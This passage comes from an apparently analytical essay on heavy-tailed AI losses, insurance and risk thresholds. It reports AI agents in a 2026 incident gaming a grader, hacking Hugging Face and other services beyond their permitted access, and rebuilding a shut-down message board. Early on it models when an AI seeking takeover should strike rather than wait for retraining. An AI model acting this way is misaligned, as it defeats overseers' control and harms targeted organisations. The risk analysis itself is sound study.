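where q is the share of failures that end in a takeover, H is the harm a takeover does, and S(x) is the exceedance probability for all other failures. Where S(x) is far below q, the curve is practically flat until it reaches H. Smaller failures say almost nothing about q. A record of 1,000 failures with no takeover shows only that q was probably below 0.3%, and q could rise with the next model.

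The second premise depends on an AI's willingness to wait. Developers replace or retrain their models every few months, so a system that waits may lose its chance. Suppose that an attempt now would succeed with probability p and a later one with probability p′, and that developers have a probability r of replacing the system or changing its goals before then. If failure and replacement are equally bad for its goals, acting now is the better choice when

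p > (1 − r) · p′.

If r and p′ are both 90%, the threshold is 9%, and a system that acts with a 10% chance of success fails nine times out of ten. If r is 10% instead, the threshold rises to 81%, and most first attempts succeed. A system also has less reason to hurry if its successors will share its goals. The premise is therefore weakest for models that developers often change in ways that alter their goals.

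Uneven capabilities count against the third premise. An AI may be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at judging its own situation, and so attempt things it cannot finish. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is an example. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had answers that the company's grader would have accepted. They kept hacking for days because they had misjudged how the grader worked, and the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

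But those agents were trying to pass a test, not to take control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The attack shows that an AI too weak for a takeover can still do something serious, but it is little evidence about whether an AI that wanted control would wait. Developers may also train away the careless failures first and leave only those in which the AI waits, which would make the all-or-nothing pattern more likely over time.

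### Dragon kings

Researchers have also studied extreme events that form a separate peak in a distribution. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls them "dragon-kings". They are kings because a monarch's fortune may lie far beyond the power law that describes the subjects' wealth, and dragons because they are a different kind of animal. Paris, for example, is several times larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. When a material cracks under stress, the small bursts of energy follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest of these bursts.

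Stock market crashes show a different mechanism that can produce extreme events, in which one day's losses help to cause the next day's. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet markets have had many crashes that large.

Sornette recounts that Osorio and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving rats a drug that strengthens the coupling between neurons. In nine rats on a low dose, the energies of seizures followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable dose, the distribution also had a bump of large seizures of a typical size. Sornette concludes that systems with weakly coupled, varied parts produce power laws, while strongly coupled, similar parts tend to act together and produce events as large as the system. This is a reason to take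 a separate peak of large AI failures seriously, because AI agents that run on the same model and share a message board are both similar and coupled.

A peak can also come from the way researchers divide the data. Some seismologists find more large earthquakes on individual faults than they would expect from the number of smaller ones. Others reply that the excess disappears when they analyse the whole region. An excess of severe failures at one AI company could likewise be an artifact of analysing that company alone.

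Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, compare ways to test for dragon kings. One statistic uses the gaps between the largest events. Let y₁ ≥ y₂ ≥ … ≥ y_n be the ordered values of ln(x/x_min), let y_(n+1) = 0, and let

z_i = i · (y_i − y_(i+1)).

If severity follows a power law, the z_i are independent and all have the same exponential distribution, with mean 1/b. To test the r largest events, the analyst divides the average of the first r gaps by the average of the rest:

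T = [(z₁ + … + z_r)/r] / [(z_(r+1) + … + z_n)/(n − r)].

Under a power law, T follows the F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom, whatever the value of b. The two largest of the seven losses used earlier were 10 and 40, and testing the top loss gives T = 0.97 and p = 0.41. The p-value would fall to 0.12 if the top loss were 400 and to 0.04 if it were 4,000. In a record this short, even a loss 400 times as large as the next is only moderate evidence of a dragon king.

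Two dragon kings of similar size can hide each other, because the gap between them is small. Statisticians call this masking. The opposite error, swamping, occurs when a huge outlier makes an ordinary neighbour look like one too. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) lists four kinds of test that handle these problems differently:

- A block test checks a fixed number of top events together.
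- An inward test starts with the largest event and works down until one looks ordinary.
- An outward test starts with the smallest suspect and works up.
- A mixture test fits an exponential distribution plus a separate bell-shaped peak to the logarithms, and asks whether the peak improves the fit.

The all-or-nothing view predicts a cluster of similar catastrophes, which suits the mixture test. In Wheatley and Sornette's simulations with 30 values, three of them clustered outliers, the mixture test detected outliers 96% of the time and the inward test only 8%. But the mixture test also raised false alarms in 16% of samples without outliers, instead of the intended 10%. All the tests depend on assuming the right main distribution. When its tail was moderately heavier than assumed, a sample of 30 still passed a check of that assumption about half the time, and the tests then gave false alarms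 in 30–50% of cases.

Nuclear accidents are the closest industrial example. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, measured radiation releases on a scale where each step means ten times as much radiation. Fifteen accidents scored above 3.5. Their power law, fitted without the exact sizes of the top four, implies about four accidents between 5 and 7 and one above 7. There were none between 5 and 7 and four above 7: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym.

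This gap is what an all-or-nothing process would produce, but four accidents are not many. The mixture test gave p = 0.04, and Wheatley and Sornette later got 0.01 from the same 15 accidents and 0.06 from the top 20. Several other tests found no significant effect. The peak is also less clear when accidents are measured by cost. Tests of the three most expensive accidents gave p-values of about 0.1. Fukushima released less radiation than Three Mile Island but cost 60 times as much, largely because of what was near the plant. A peak in the number of AI agents that misbehave could likewise disappear when analysts measure the harm in dollars.

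### Effective ceilings

People who expect a truncated tail accept that AI failures can spread, but think isolation, monitoring and limited access will stop them before the harm becomes extreme. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* supports a version of this view. It says OpenAI did not sufficiently monitor its agents or prepare to stop them, so better management could have limited the attack. OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' reasoning.

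The limited damage so far does not show that severity has a ceiling. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, so the low harm may reflect the choice of target. One repair had already failed. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had been using as a message board, but by 8 July the agents had found a way to create a new message board.

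Loss records can reveal a ceiling only if, without it, several losses would have passed it. Under an unlimited power law, n events above x_min should include n · (H/x_min)^(−b) events above a level H. If that number is 3, the chance of seeing none is about 5%. Evidence for a ceiling at H therefore takes about

n = 3 · (H/x_min)^b

events. For a ceiling 1,000 times as high as x_min, this is 3,000 events at b = 1 and about 380 at b = 0.7. The analyst also has to choose H before looking at the data, because no record contains a loss larger than its own maximum. For nuclear accidents, Wheatley and colleagues found no sign that costs had yet reached an upper limit.

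Other evidence is easier to get. If access limits harm, losses caused by agents that can spend up to $10,000 should stop at a lower level than losses caused by agents that can spend up to $1 million. Developers can also test a barrier directly. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, they need 299 independent trials without a failure. The trials have to involve systems as capable as those the barrier will face, since a barrier that holds against this year's model may not hold against the next. The best evidence from real incidents would be a record of failures that were growing quickly until a particular barrier stopped them.

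### No stable distribution

Fitting a tail to past losses assumes that future losses will come from the same distribution. But developers replace models within months, users give them new tasks, and attackers adapt to each new defence, so last year's losses may have come from systems that no longer exist. Trout and colleagues write that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the largest risks, which implies that the shape of the distribution can change. Yet *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes a way to model losses from advanced AI, assumes that the process generating events stays the same over time.

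Some nuclear experts have made the same objection about reactors, concluding that nobody could know the risk because each accident happened in a somewhat different industry. After the Windscale fire in 1957, designers adopted multiple barriers against radiation leaks. After Three Mile Island in 1979, operators got full-scale simulators of their own control rooms. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers routinely find stable patterns among clients who learn from their losses, and that analysts can test for change.

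Their own tests found that the cost distribution changed around 1980. For accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail went from roughly exponential to a power law with b ≈ 0.55. Better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the median. The tests detected no difference between the 1980s and later years. This reply works less well for AI, because the later nuclear period had 59 accidents in about 35 years, whereas an AI model may be in use for less than a year.

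A change in the distribution over time can also make an event look like a dragon king. Thirteen epidemics killed more than 10,000 people between 1900 and 1960, but only one did between 1960 and 2015. Wheatley and Sornette tested the older epidemics against a tail fitted to those since 1960 and called them outliers, including a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947 (p = 0.002). That p-value cannot be right, because the fitted tail predicts about four outbreaks of more than 10,000 deaths among the 168 it covers. The 1918 influenza, which killed about 50 million people, lies far outside that tail. But sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics changed the distribution between the two periods, so an older epidemic may be an outlier because of its era rather than because of a special mechanism.

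Analysts can let the parameters vary instead of assuming that they are fixed. Wheatley and colleagues modelled the accident rate per reactor as exp(β₀ + β₁t), where t is time, and the same form works for the tail index. A simpler method gives recent losses more weight:

b̂ = Σ w_i / Σ w_i · ln(x_i/x_min), with w_i = 2^(−a_i/h),

where a_i is the age of loss i and h is the age at which its weight has halved. With 20 losses a year above x_min and h at six months, the estimate is about as precise as one from 29 equally weighted losses. If b is 0.7, its standard error is 0.13. Raising h to two years halves the error but makes the estimate slower to register a change.

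These methods can track gradual change but cannot predict a jump. A forecaster who is unsure of b for the next model should average the probabilities under each plausible value, as with the uncertain exponent for terrorist attacks. The objection therefore rules out applying one old exponent to AI for decades, but not using recent losses to forecast the next few months.

### The chance of a warning

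Suppose that severity follows a stable power law with tail exponent b, that events are independent, and that a catastrophe is an event of severity x or more. A warning shot is a smaller failure of the same kind, say one with severity between x/10 and x. An event that reaches x/10 also reaches x with probability 10^(−b), so this is the probability that the catastrophe comes without a warning shot. The average number of warning shots before the catastrophe is 10^b − 1.

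| Tail index b | No earlier event of at least x/10 | No earlier event of at least x/100 | Average number of events between x/10 and x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 4% | 4 |
| 0.35 | 45% | 20% | 1.2 |

These figures do not depend on x or on how often events happen, but the frequency does determine how much time people have after a warning. If b is 0.7 and events of at least x/10 happen once a year, the catastrophe comes an average of five years after the first warning, but there is an 18% chance that it comes within one year.

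A ceiling on severity makes warnings more likely. With b = 1 and a ceiling at 2x, the chance of no warning falls from 10% to 5%. The all-or-nothing view implies that warnings are less likely. Suppose that 1 failure in 10,000 is a takeover and the rest follow a power law with b = 1 and x_min = 1. The first event of at least 100,000 units then has a 92% chance of reaching a million. In the other 8% of cases, the warning would be an ordinary accident, which would provide little evidence about takeovers.

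If the distribution keeps changing, no fixed figure applies. A new model that lowered b from 1 to 0.5 would raise the chance that the next event of at least x/10 reaches x from 10% to 32%, regardless of how many warnings there had been with earlier models. Sornette is more hopeful about dragon kings, because the feedback that produces them may be visible beforehand. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports successful warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and several falls in Chinese stocks. These successes are weak evidence without a count of false alarms. Still, developers could watch for growing communication among agents without waiting for a medium-sized disaster.

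A mild first incident is weak evidence that later ones will be mild. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for inferring that they will be, and compares this to dismissing a hurricane because its outermost cloud brings only light rain. A small update is reasonable if b is unknown. Someone who thinks b is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.5 and then sees a first event smaller than 10 times x_min should lower the probability of 0.7 from 50% to 45%. But the incident also shows that such events happen, which may raise the estimate of their frequency by much more.

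### Responses to the 2026 incidents

A warning prevents nothing unless people notice it and respond well. Let p = 10^(−b), and suppose that after each warning people have a probability s of making the catastrophe impossible. The probability that it eventually happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) · s).

At b = 0.7, this is 20% if people always respond effectively to warnings, 50% if they respond effectively to one warning in four, and 100% if they never do.

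Yudkowsky and Soares expect s to be low. They argue that Apollo engineers could trace the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to its probable causes and fix them, but AI developers cannot yet explain their models' failures in that way. They also note that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory leak was a possible cause. They imagine companies responding to a disaster caused by a weak AI by calling for more capable AI, though they admit this may be too cynical.

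People also missed early signs in 2026. OpenAI reports that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems and made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki before they attacked Hugging Face. Smaller events did come before the larger one, as one would expect under a power law, but the public learned of both only in September, so they could not serve as public warnings.

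OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but people disagree about what it warns of. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats it as a warning to those who defend hospitals, banks and utilities. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI for defence, while others feared that open models could soon carry out such attacks. The alliance resembles the response Yudkowsky and Soares imagined, in which people use a disaster to argue for more AI.

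Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that some people do not see the attack as a warning, either because they think it was a marketing stunt or because they think it does not matter when AI has no intentions of its own. It answers that OpenAI had little to gain from losing control of its models, and that a company under attack has the same problem whether or not the attacker has intentions. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, explains that the research group Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of this, based on experts' assessments and tests of hacking ability.

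The response was nevertheless more than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw after earlier signs. Researchers and policy experts told Fortune (2026) that the attack could lead to regulation. 80,000 Hours lists what followed by mid-September:

- 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development.
- OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold.
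- More than 100 companies signed a pledge on cyber defence, without binding commitments.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

None of these steps was yet a binding rule for the whole industry. They are evidence that people will respond to some failures short of a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they would respond in time. The attack was unusually easy to blame on AI because OpenAI confirmed that its own models were responsible.

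## What a heavy tail would mean for insurance and safety limits

Insurers, regulators and AI companies have to act before anyone knows the shape of the tail. A heavy tail would change whether pooling risks makes losses easier to bear, how much a clean safety record proves, where to set limits on accidents, and how much to spend on avoiding the worst ones.

### Pooling losses

Insurance normally works because averages are steadier than single losses. If 10,000 firms face independent losses with a finite variance, the average loss varies only a hundredth as much as one firm's loss. An insurer can therefore charge each firm a little more than the mean and expect to stay solvent.

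Pooling has the opposite effect when losses follow a power law with b below 1, so that the mean is infinite. The largest of n losses is typically about x_min · n^(1/b), and it makes up much of the total. Dividing by n gives a typical loss per policy that grows as

n^(1/b − 1).

With a tail exponent of b = 0.7, the typical loss per policy is about 7 times as large in a pool of 100 policies as for a single policy, and about 50 times as large in a pool of 10,000. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by showing how the spread of the average of n losses changes under three standard distributions. It shrinks as 1/√n for the normal distribution, stays the same for the Cauchy distribution (b = 1), and grows in proportion to n for the Lévy distribution (b = ½).

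Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, prove a stronger result. For independent losses with the same power law and b ≤ 1, spreading a fixed exposure over more of them raises the probability of exceeding every threshold. Suppose two firms agree to share their losses equally. Each firm's share passes a large threshold x mainly when one of the two losses passes 2x, so with x_min = 1 the probability is roughly

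2 · (2x)^(−b) = 2^(1−b) · x^(−b).

At b = 0.7, this is 23% higher than if each firm had kept its own loss, and at b = 1.5 it is 29% lower. The proof also covers insurance that pays only the part of a loss above a threshold, so passing the largest losses to a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) does not avoid the problem. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) argues that firms with infinite-mean losses gain nothing from sharing them and so may not share them.

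### How policy limits help

Real policies have limits. If an insurer pays at most L on each policy, its payments have a finite mean and variance whatever the tail of the underlying losses. With x_min = 1, the mean payment per loss is

1 + (L^(1−b) − 1)/(1 − b).

The table uses b = 0.7 and assumes one independent loss per policy. Its last column gives the number of policies at which the standard deviation of the average payment falls to 5% of the mean.

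| Limit | Mean payment | Chance that a loss passes the limit | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × x_min | 11 × x_min | 1 in 25 | 1,650 |
| 1,000 × x_min | 24 × x_min | 1 in 126 | 8,000 |
| 1 million × x_min | 208 × x_min | 1 in 16,000 | 900,000 |

A limit therefore restores the benefit of pooling only if it is low enough for the size of the pool. The largest of 100 losses is typically about 700 times x_min, so a limit of a million times x_min would hardly ever apply. This helps to explain why Pal and colleagues report that pooling can fail even with a curtailed tail.

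*Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (Lopez and Nkameni, 2026) relies on limits to treat an insurer's total losses in ordinary years as approximately normally distributed. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI subscriptions, where a provider collects a fixed fee and bears an uncertain computing cost. In simulations that held the overall average cost constant, including a small group of very heavy users raised the average cost of the worst 1% of periods by only 2–4%, because a usage cap limited their consumption.

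A policy limit caps what the insurer pays, and the policyholder or the victims bear the rest of the harm. If the tail exponent b is below 1, this uncovered harm still has an infinite mean.

Policy limits also fail to protect an insurer when one event triggers many policies. Ten thousand policies with a limit of $1 million each could cost $10 billion if the policyholders all relied on the same faulty model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with a hurricane, which has an outside trigger and a measurable intensity. A change to an AI model can harm every firm that uses it without an outside trigger or a measurable intensity, which makes the combined loss hard to price.

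Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures at AI model providers. Enforcing this exclusion requires evidence of where the error arose, and to get it an investigator may have to rerun the same request on the underlying model without the customer's own software. As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI.

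### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cost less than roughly $50 billion, such as a failure in the AI supply chain. They compare these with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost no private cover for larger catastrophes, which include terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb about what the insurance market can bear and does not come from a fitted severity distribution.

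For losses above the line, they suggest several sources of money:

- A mutual, owned by the leading AI companies, would insure its members against catastrophes, as a mutual of nuclear operators does.
- Catastrophe bonds would pay investors high interest, but the investors would lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happened. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.
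- Governments would pay for losses beyond what the industry could bear.

The American system for nuclear accidents already combines layers of coverage. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. A mutual insurer owned by AI companies would pool risk poorly because it would have few members, probably with similar technology. Its main advantage would be giving each member a financial reason to check the others' safety.

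Insurance can also affect the size of a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster that did $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. If indirect costs grow faster than direct damage, total losses have a lower tail index, and so a heavier tail, than direct losses.

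### Estimates without loss records

An insurer with little data can get very different prices from the same losses, depending on how it estimates the tail. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several tail estimators, including some that remove or trim the largest values, to the 3,792 cyber losses that Malavasi and colleagues also studied. The premiums ranged from affordable to so high that the risk was effectively uninsurable. Insurers would have even less to work with for AI catastrophes, which have no comparable loss record.

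One alternative is to start from detailed scenarios. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* proposes doing this repeatedly for AI. One team writes a scenario that specifies who does what, where and with what consequences. A separate group of underwriters then estimates the scenario's annual probability and the loss it would cause. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people then ride in them.

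Combining such estimates gives points on an exceedance curve. In an invented example with three separate scenarios, experts expect a $1 billion loss once in 100 years, a $20 billion loss once in 1,000 years and a $500 billion loss once in 10,000 years. The scenarios add $10 million, $20 million and $50 million to the expected annual loss, so the rarest one contributes the most. If its true probability were ten times higher than estimated, the total would rise from $80 million to $530 million.

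The method in *Dark Speculation* makes people consider events missing from the record, but it cannot check the resulting estimates. It assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that losses have a finite mean. If experts consistently underestimate unfamiliar disasters, asking them about more scenarios will not correct the error. The estimated total loss also leaves out any disaster nobody imagined.

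Cloud outages, which have already happened, offer a more concrete starting point. Lopez and Nkameni calculate what an outage costs one firm from its daily cost a, the length of the outage T, the time U until a backup starts, the share r of the loss that remains once the backup is running, and the recovery time V. If the backup starts before the outage ends, the loss is

a · [U + r(T − U)] + a · r · V/2.

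Suppose a firm loses $1 million a day during a three-day outage, and its losses then fall steadily to zero over two days of recovery. It loses $4 million in total. If a backup halves the rate of loss from the second day on, the total is $2.5 million. An insurer can add up such losses across all customers of one provider to see whether it could pay them.

The chosen scenario shows how severe a massive outage could be but not how often one would occur, and Lopez and Nkameni consider that probability impossible to estimate accurately. They use the scenario to advise insurers on balancing their customers across providers, which is harder in AI because three providers dominate the market. An outage is also mild in one respect, because everyone notices it at once, whereas a model that gives subtly wrong answers could cause harm for months before anyone stopped using it.

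### What a clean record proves

Suppose that each event has a probability p of being a catastrophe, independently of the others. The probability of N events without a catastrophe is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

If each of N independent events has probability p = 3/N of being a catastrophe, the chance of seeing no catastrophes is about e^(−3), or 5%. A higher p would make that even less likely, so N events without a catastrophe give an upper bound on p of about 3/N with 95% confidence.

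This bound barely constrains expected harm. Suppose 1,000 recorded losses average $100,000, none exceeds $1 million, and the worst possible loss is $1 trillion. The record is compatible with up to 3 in 1,000 losses reaching $1 trillion, which would add $3 billion to the mean, or 30,000 times the observed average. If the analyst assumed that losses were exponential, the same record would fix the mean to within about 6%, but nearly all of that precision would come from the assumption about the tail.

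A large number of queries can make a short safety record look more reassuring than it is. If an AI service answers a trillion queries in a year without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe is about 3 in a trillion per query. That bound still allows an average of three catastrophes in the next trillion queries. If use stays constant, T years without a catastrophe show only that the rate is below about 3/T a year, however many queries the service answers each year.

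No single AI failure is known to have killed 1,000 people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if use had been constant, this record alone would show only that such failures happen less than about 0.75 times a year. Showing that they happen less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without one. But use has grown, and developers have replaced the models many times, so most of the record comes from systems less capable than current ones.

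Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. The same caution applies to this estimate, because it is evidence about common incidents, and catastrophes may have different causes.

The risk may be much lower than the bound, and a company may have good evidence that it is, such as tests showing that a model cannot do what a particular catastrophe would require. The safety claim then depends on those tests, and the absence of a catastrophe so far strengthens it only slightly.

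### Limits on frequency and severity together

Some industries set numerical limits on rare accidents. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year, is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Confirming the aviation limit from experience alone would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, so engineers have to combine evidence about separate parts.

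A single probability does not distinguish an accident that kills ten people from one that kills 10,000. A frequency-number curve, or F–N curve, does. It plots the annual frequency of accidents that kill at least x people,

F(x) = λ · P(X ≥ x),

where λ is the number of accidents a year. Both axes are logarithmic. The nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a related limit for reactors in 1967, based on releases of radioactive iodine instead of deaths, and dam regulators use similar charts.

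A regulator can draw a limit on the chart of the form

F(x) ≤ C/x^a.

The slope, −a, expresses how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. With a = 1, accidents that kill at least ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of severity is allowed to contribute the same number of expected deaths. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams, 0.001 expected deaths a year, follows this principle. With a = 2, as in a Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, accidents that kill at least ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer.

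When deaths per accident have a heavy tail, making accidents rarer may not be enough to meet a limit on how often accidents kill x or more people. Suppose that the limit is 0.001/x a year, that a plant has a fatal accident once in 10,000 years, and that deaths per accident follow a power law with x_min = 1 and tail exponent b = 0.7. The plant meets the limit up to about 2,150 deaths and exceeds it beyond that. Making all accidents ten times rarer moves the crossing point to 4.6 million deaths but does not remove it. Whenever b is less than the power of x in the limit's denominator, the plant exceeds the limit at some number of deaths, unless something caps deaths below that number. With a limit of 0.001/x², the original plant would already exceed it at six deaths.

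In a 1997 paper, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander objected that such lines can lead to inconsistent decisions. For example, a plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people once in 90,000 years narrowly fails the limit of 0.001/x. A plant exactly on the limit for every severity up to 10,000 deaths passes, although it kills about nine times as many people on average. This is a good reason to look at expected deaths as well as the line, but the whole curve still needs to be considered because the expected number of deaths doesn't show how those deaths are distributed.

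*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses F–N charts as a way to express limits for AI, but doesn't argue that such limits should be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specific safety measures. Many also increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines.

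Limiting the marginal risk from each new model is a poor substitute for limiting the total risk. If each model raises the annual probability of a disaster by 10% relative to the models already available, every release may look acceptable, but after 20 releases the probability is almost seven times as high.

Capability thresholds are easier to defend than numerical risk limits, because developers can test abilities more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But a threshold can currently leave the accepted level of risk unstated, and a numerical limit could help developers set the threshold. Suppose that society accepts a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that ten groups a year would attempt one. Each group's chance of success with the model's help could then be at most 1 in 100,000. The number of groups would be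 very uncertain, but writing it down would let others challenge it.

### Precaution when the worst case dominates

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of prevention with the expected harm it avoids. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this comparison can break down when the tail is heavy, a result he called the dismal theorem.

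Let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of future to present consumption, so that Y = 0 means no change and large negative values mean disaster. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more when people are poorer, with its value proportional to e^(−ηY), where η > 0 measures aversion to risk. The present value of one guaranteed unit in the future is then proportional to the average of e^(−ηY).

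If Y follows a normal distribution with a known variance, this average is finite. But if the forecaster has to estimate the variance from limited data, the forecast for Y has a power-law tail, as forecasts with uncertain parameters often do. As Y falls, its probability density then shrinks only like a power of |Y|, while e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. This seems to imply that society should give up almost anything now to guarantee a little consumption in the worst future.

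William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that this conclusion needs special assumptions. The tail must be heavy enough, consumption must be able to fall arbitrarily close to zero, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption falls. At Y = −10, for example, consumption is 1/22,000 of its present level, and with η = 2 an extra unit is worth 485 million times as much as today. Nordhaus also objected that the same assumptions would justify unlimited spending against even a tiny probability of extinction, and societies don't behave that way.

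Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions about near-total ruin. If consumption could not fall below 1% of its present level, an extra unit would be worth at most 10,000 times as much as it is now, with η = 2, and the average would be finite. Weitzman did not take the infinity literally either. The answer depends on the assumed minimum level of consumption, about which there is almost no evidence, just as a mean loss can depend on the assumed maximum loss.

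In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues make a different argument that does not depend on a heavy tail. It concerns ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. If each exposure has a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n exposures is (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of survival is about 37% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 years. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not apply to risks of global ruin, and that the burden of proving safety should fall on those who want to take such risks. They do not extend this conclusion to harms that stay local, however severe.

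This argument depends on the risk staying at the same level. If the annual risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year, the total probability of ruin is only about 1 in 500, even over an unlimited period. The argument also depends on it being safe to refuse the risk. A technology that might cause one catastrophe could help prevent another, so using it and refusing it may both carry some risk of ruin.

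Weitzman's argument depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how much people would pay to avoid it. Nordhaus questions whether Weitzman's assumptions about these are realistic. Taleb and colleagues focus on whether the harm could be global and irreversible and whether the risk recurs. Their approach seems the most useful for an AI catastrophe that would end humanity, because it directs attention to reducing the risk with each new generation of models. It does not justify treating every AI accident as if it could end humanity.

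### Fewer failures or smaller ones

Suppose an AI service has 100 independent failures a year, and losses follow a power law with b = 0.7 and x_min = $10,000. Its developers can either prevent 90% of failures of every size, or restrict the system's access so that any failure that would have cost more than $100 million costs $100 million instead.

The table gives the expected annual loss under two assumptions about the largest loss possible without new restrictions. It also gives the expected annual loss for an exponential distribution with the same median.

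| Severity distribution | No change | 90% fewer failures | Cap of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, largest possible loss $100 billion | $417 million | $42 million | $50 million |
| Power law, largest possible loss $10 trillion | $1.7 billion | $167 million | $50 million |
| Exponential | $3.9 million | $0.4 million | $3.9 million |

If losses are exponentially distributed, the cap is useless and developers should prevent failures instead. Under the power law with the lower ceiling, the two measures reduce expected losses by similar amounts. With the higher ceiling, the cap reduces them by more than three times as much as prevention does. The cap's benefit is also easier to predict, because the expected loss under the cap does not depend on how large the worst loss could otherwise be.

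The cap would look worse than preventing 90% of failures in most years. Without the cap, a loss above $100 million happens only about once in six years, so the developers would usually see no benefit from it. Prevention would reduce the number of losses immediately, but it would still leave about a 1 in 320 chance each year of a loss of at least $1 billion, compared with 1 in 32 before.

In practice, a restriction meant to cap losses may not always work. If it failed to contain 1 in 100 incidents, regardless of how large the loss would become, the expected annual loss would be $54 million with the lower ceiling and $67 million with the higher one. The chance of a loss of at least $1 billion would be about 1 in 3,200 a year, still a tenth of the chance under the prevention plan. That advantage would disappear if the incidents most likely to become enormous were also the most likely to get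 past the restriction, as they might be with an AI system that was trying to escape it.
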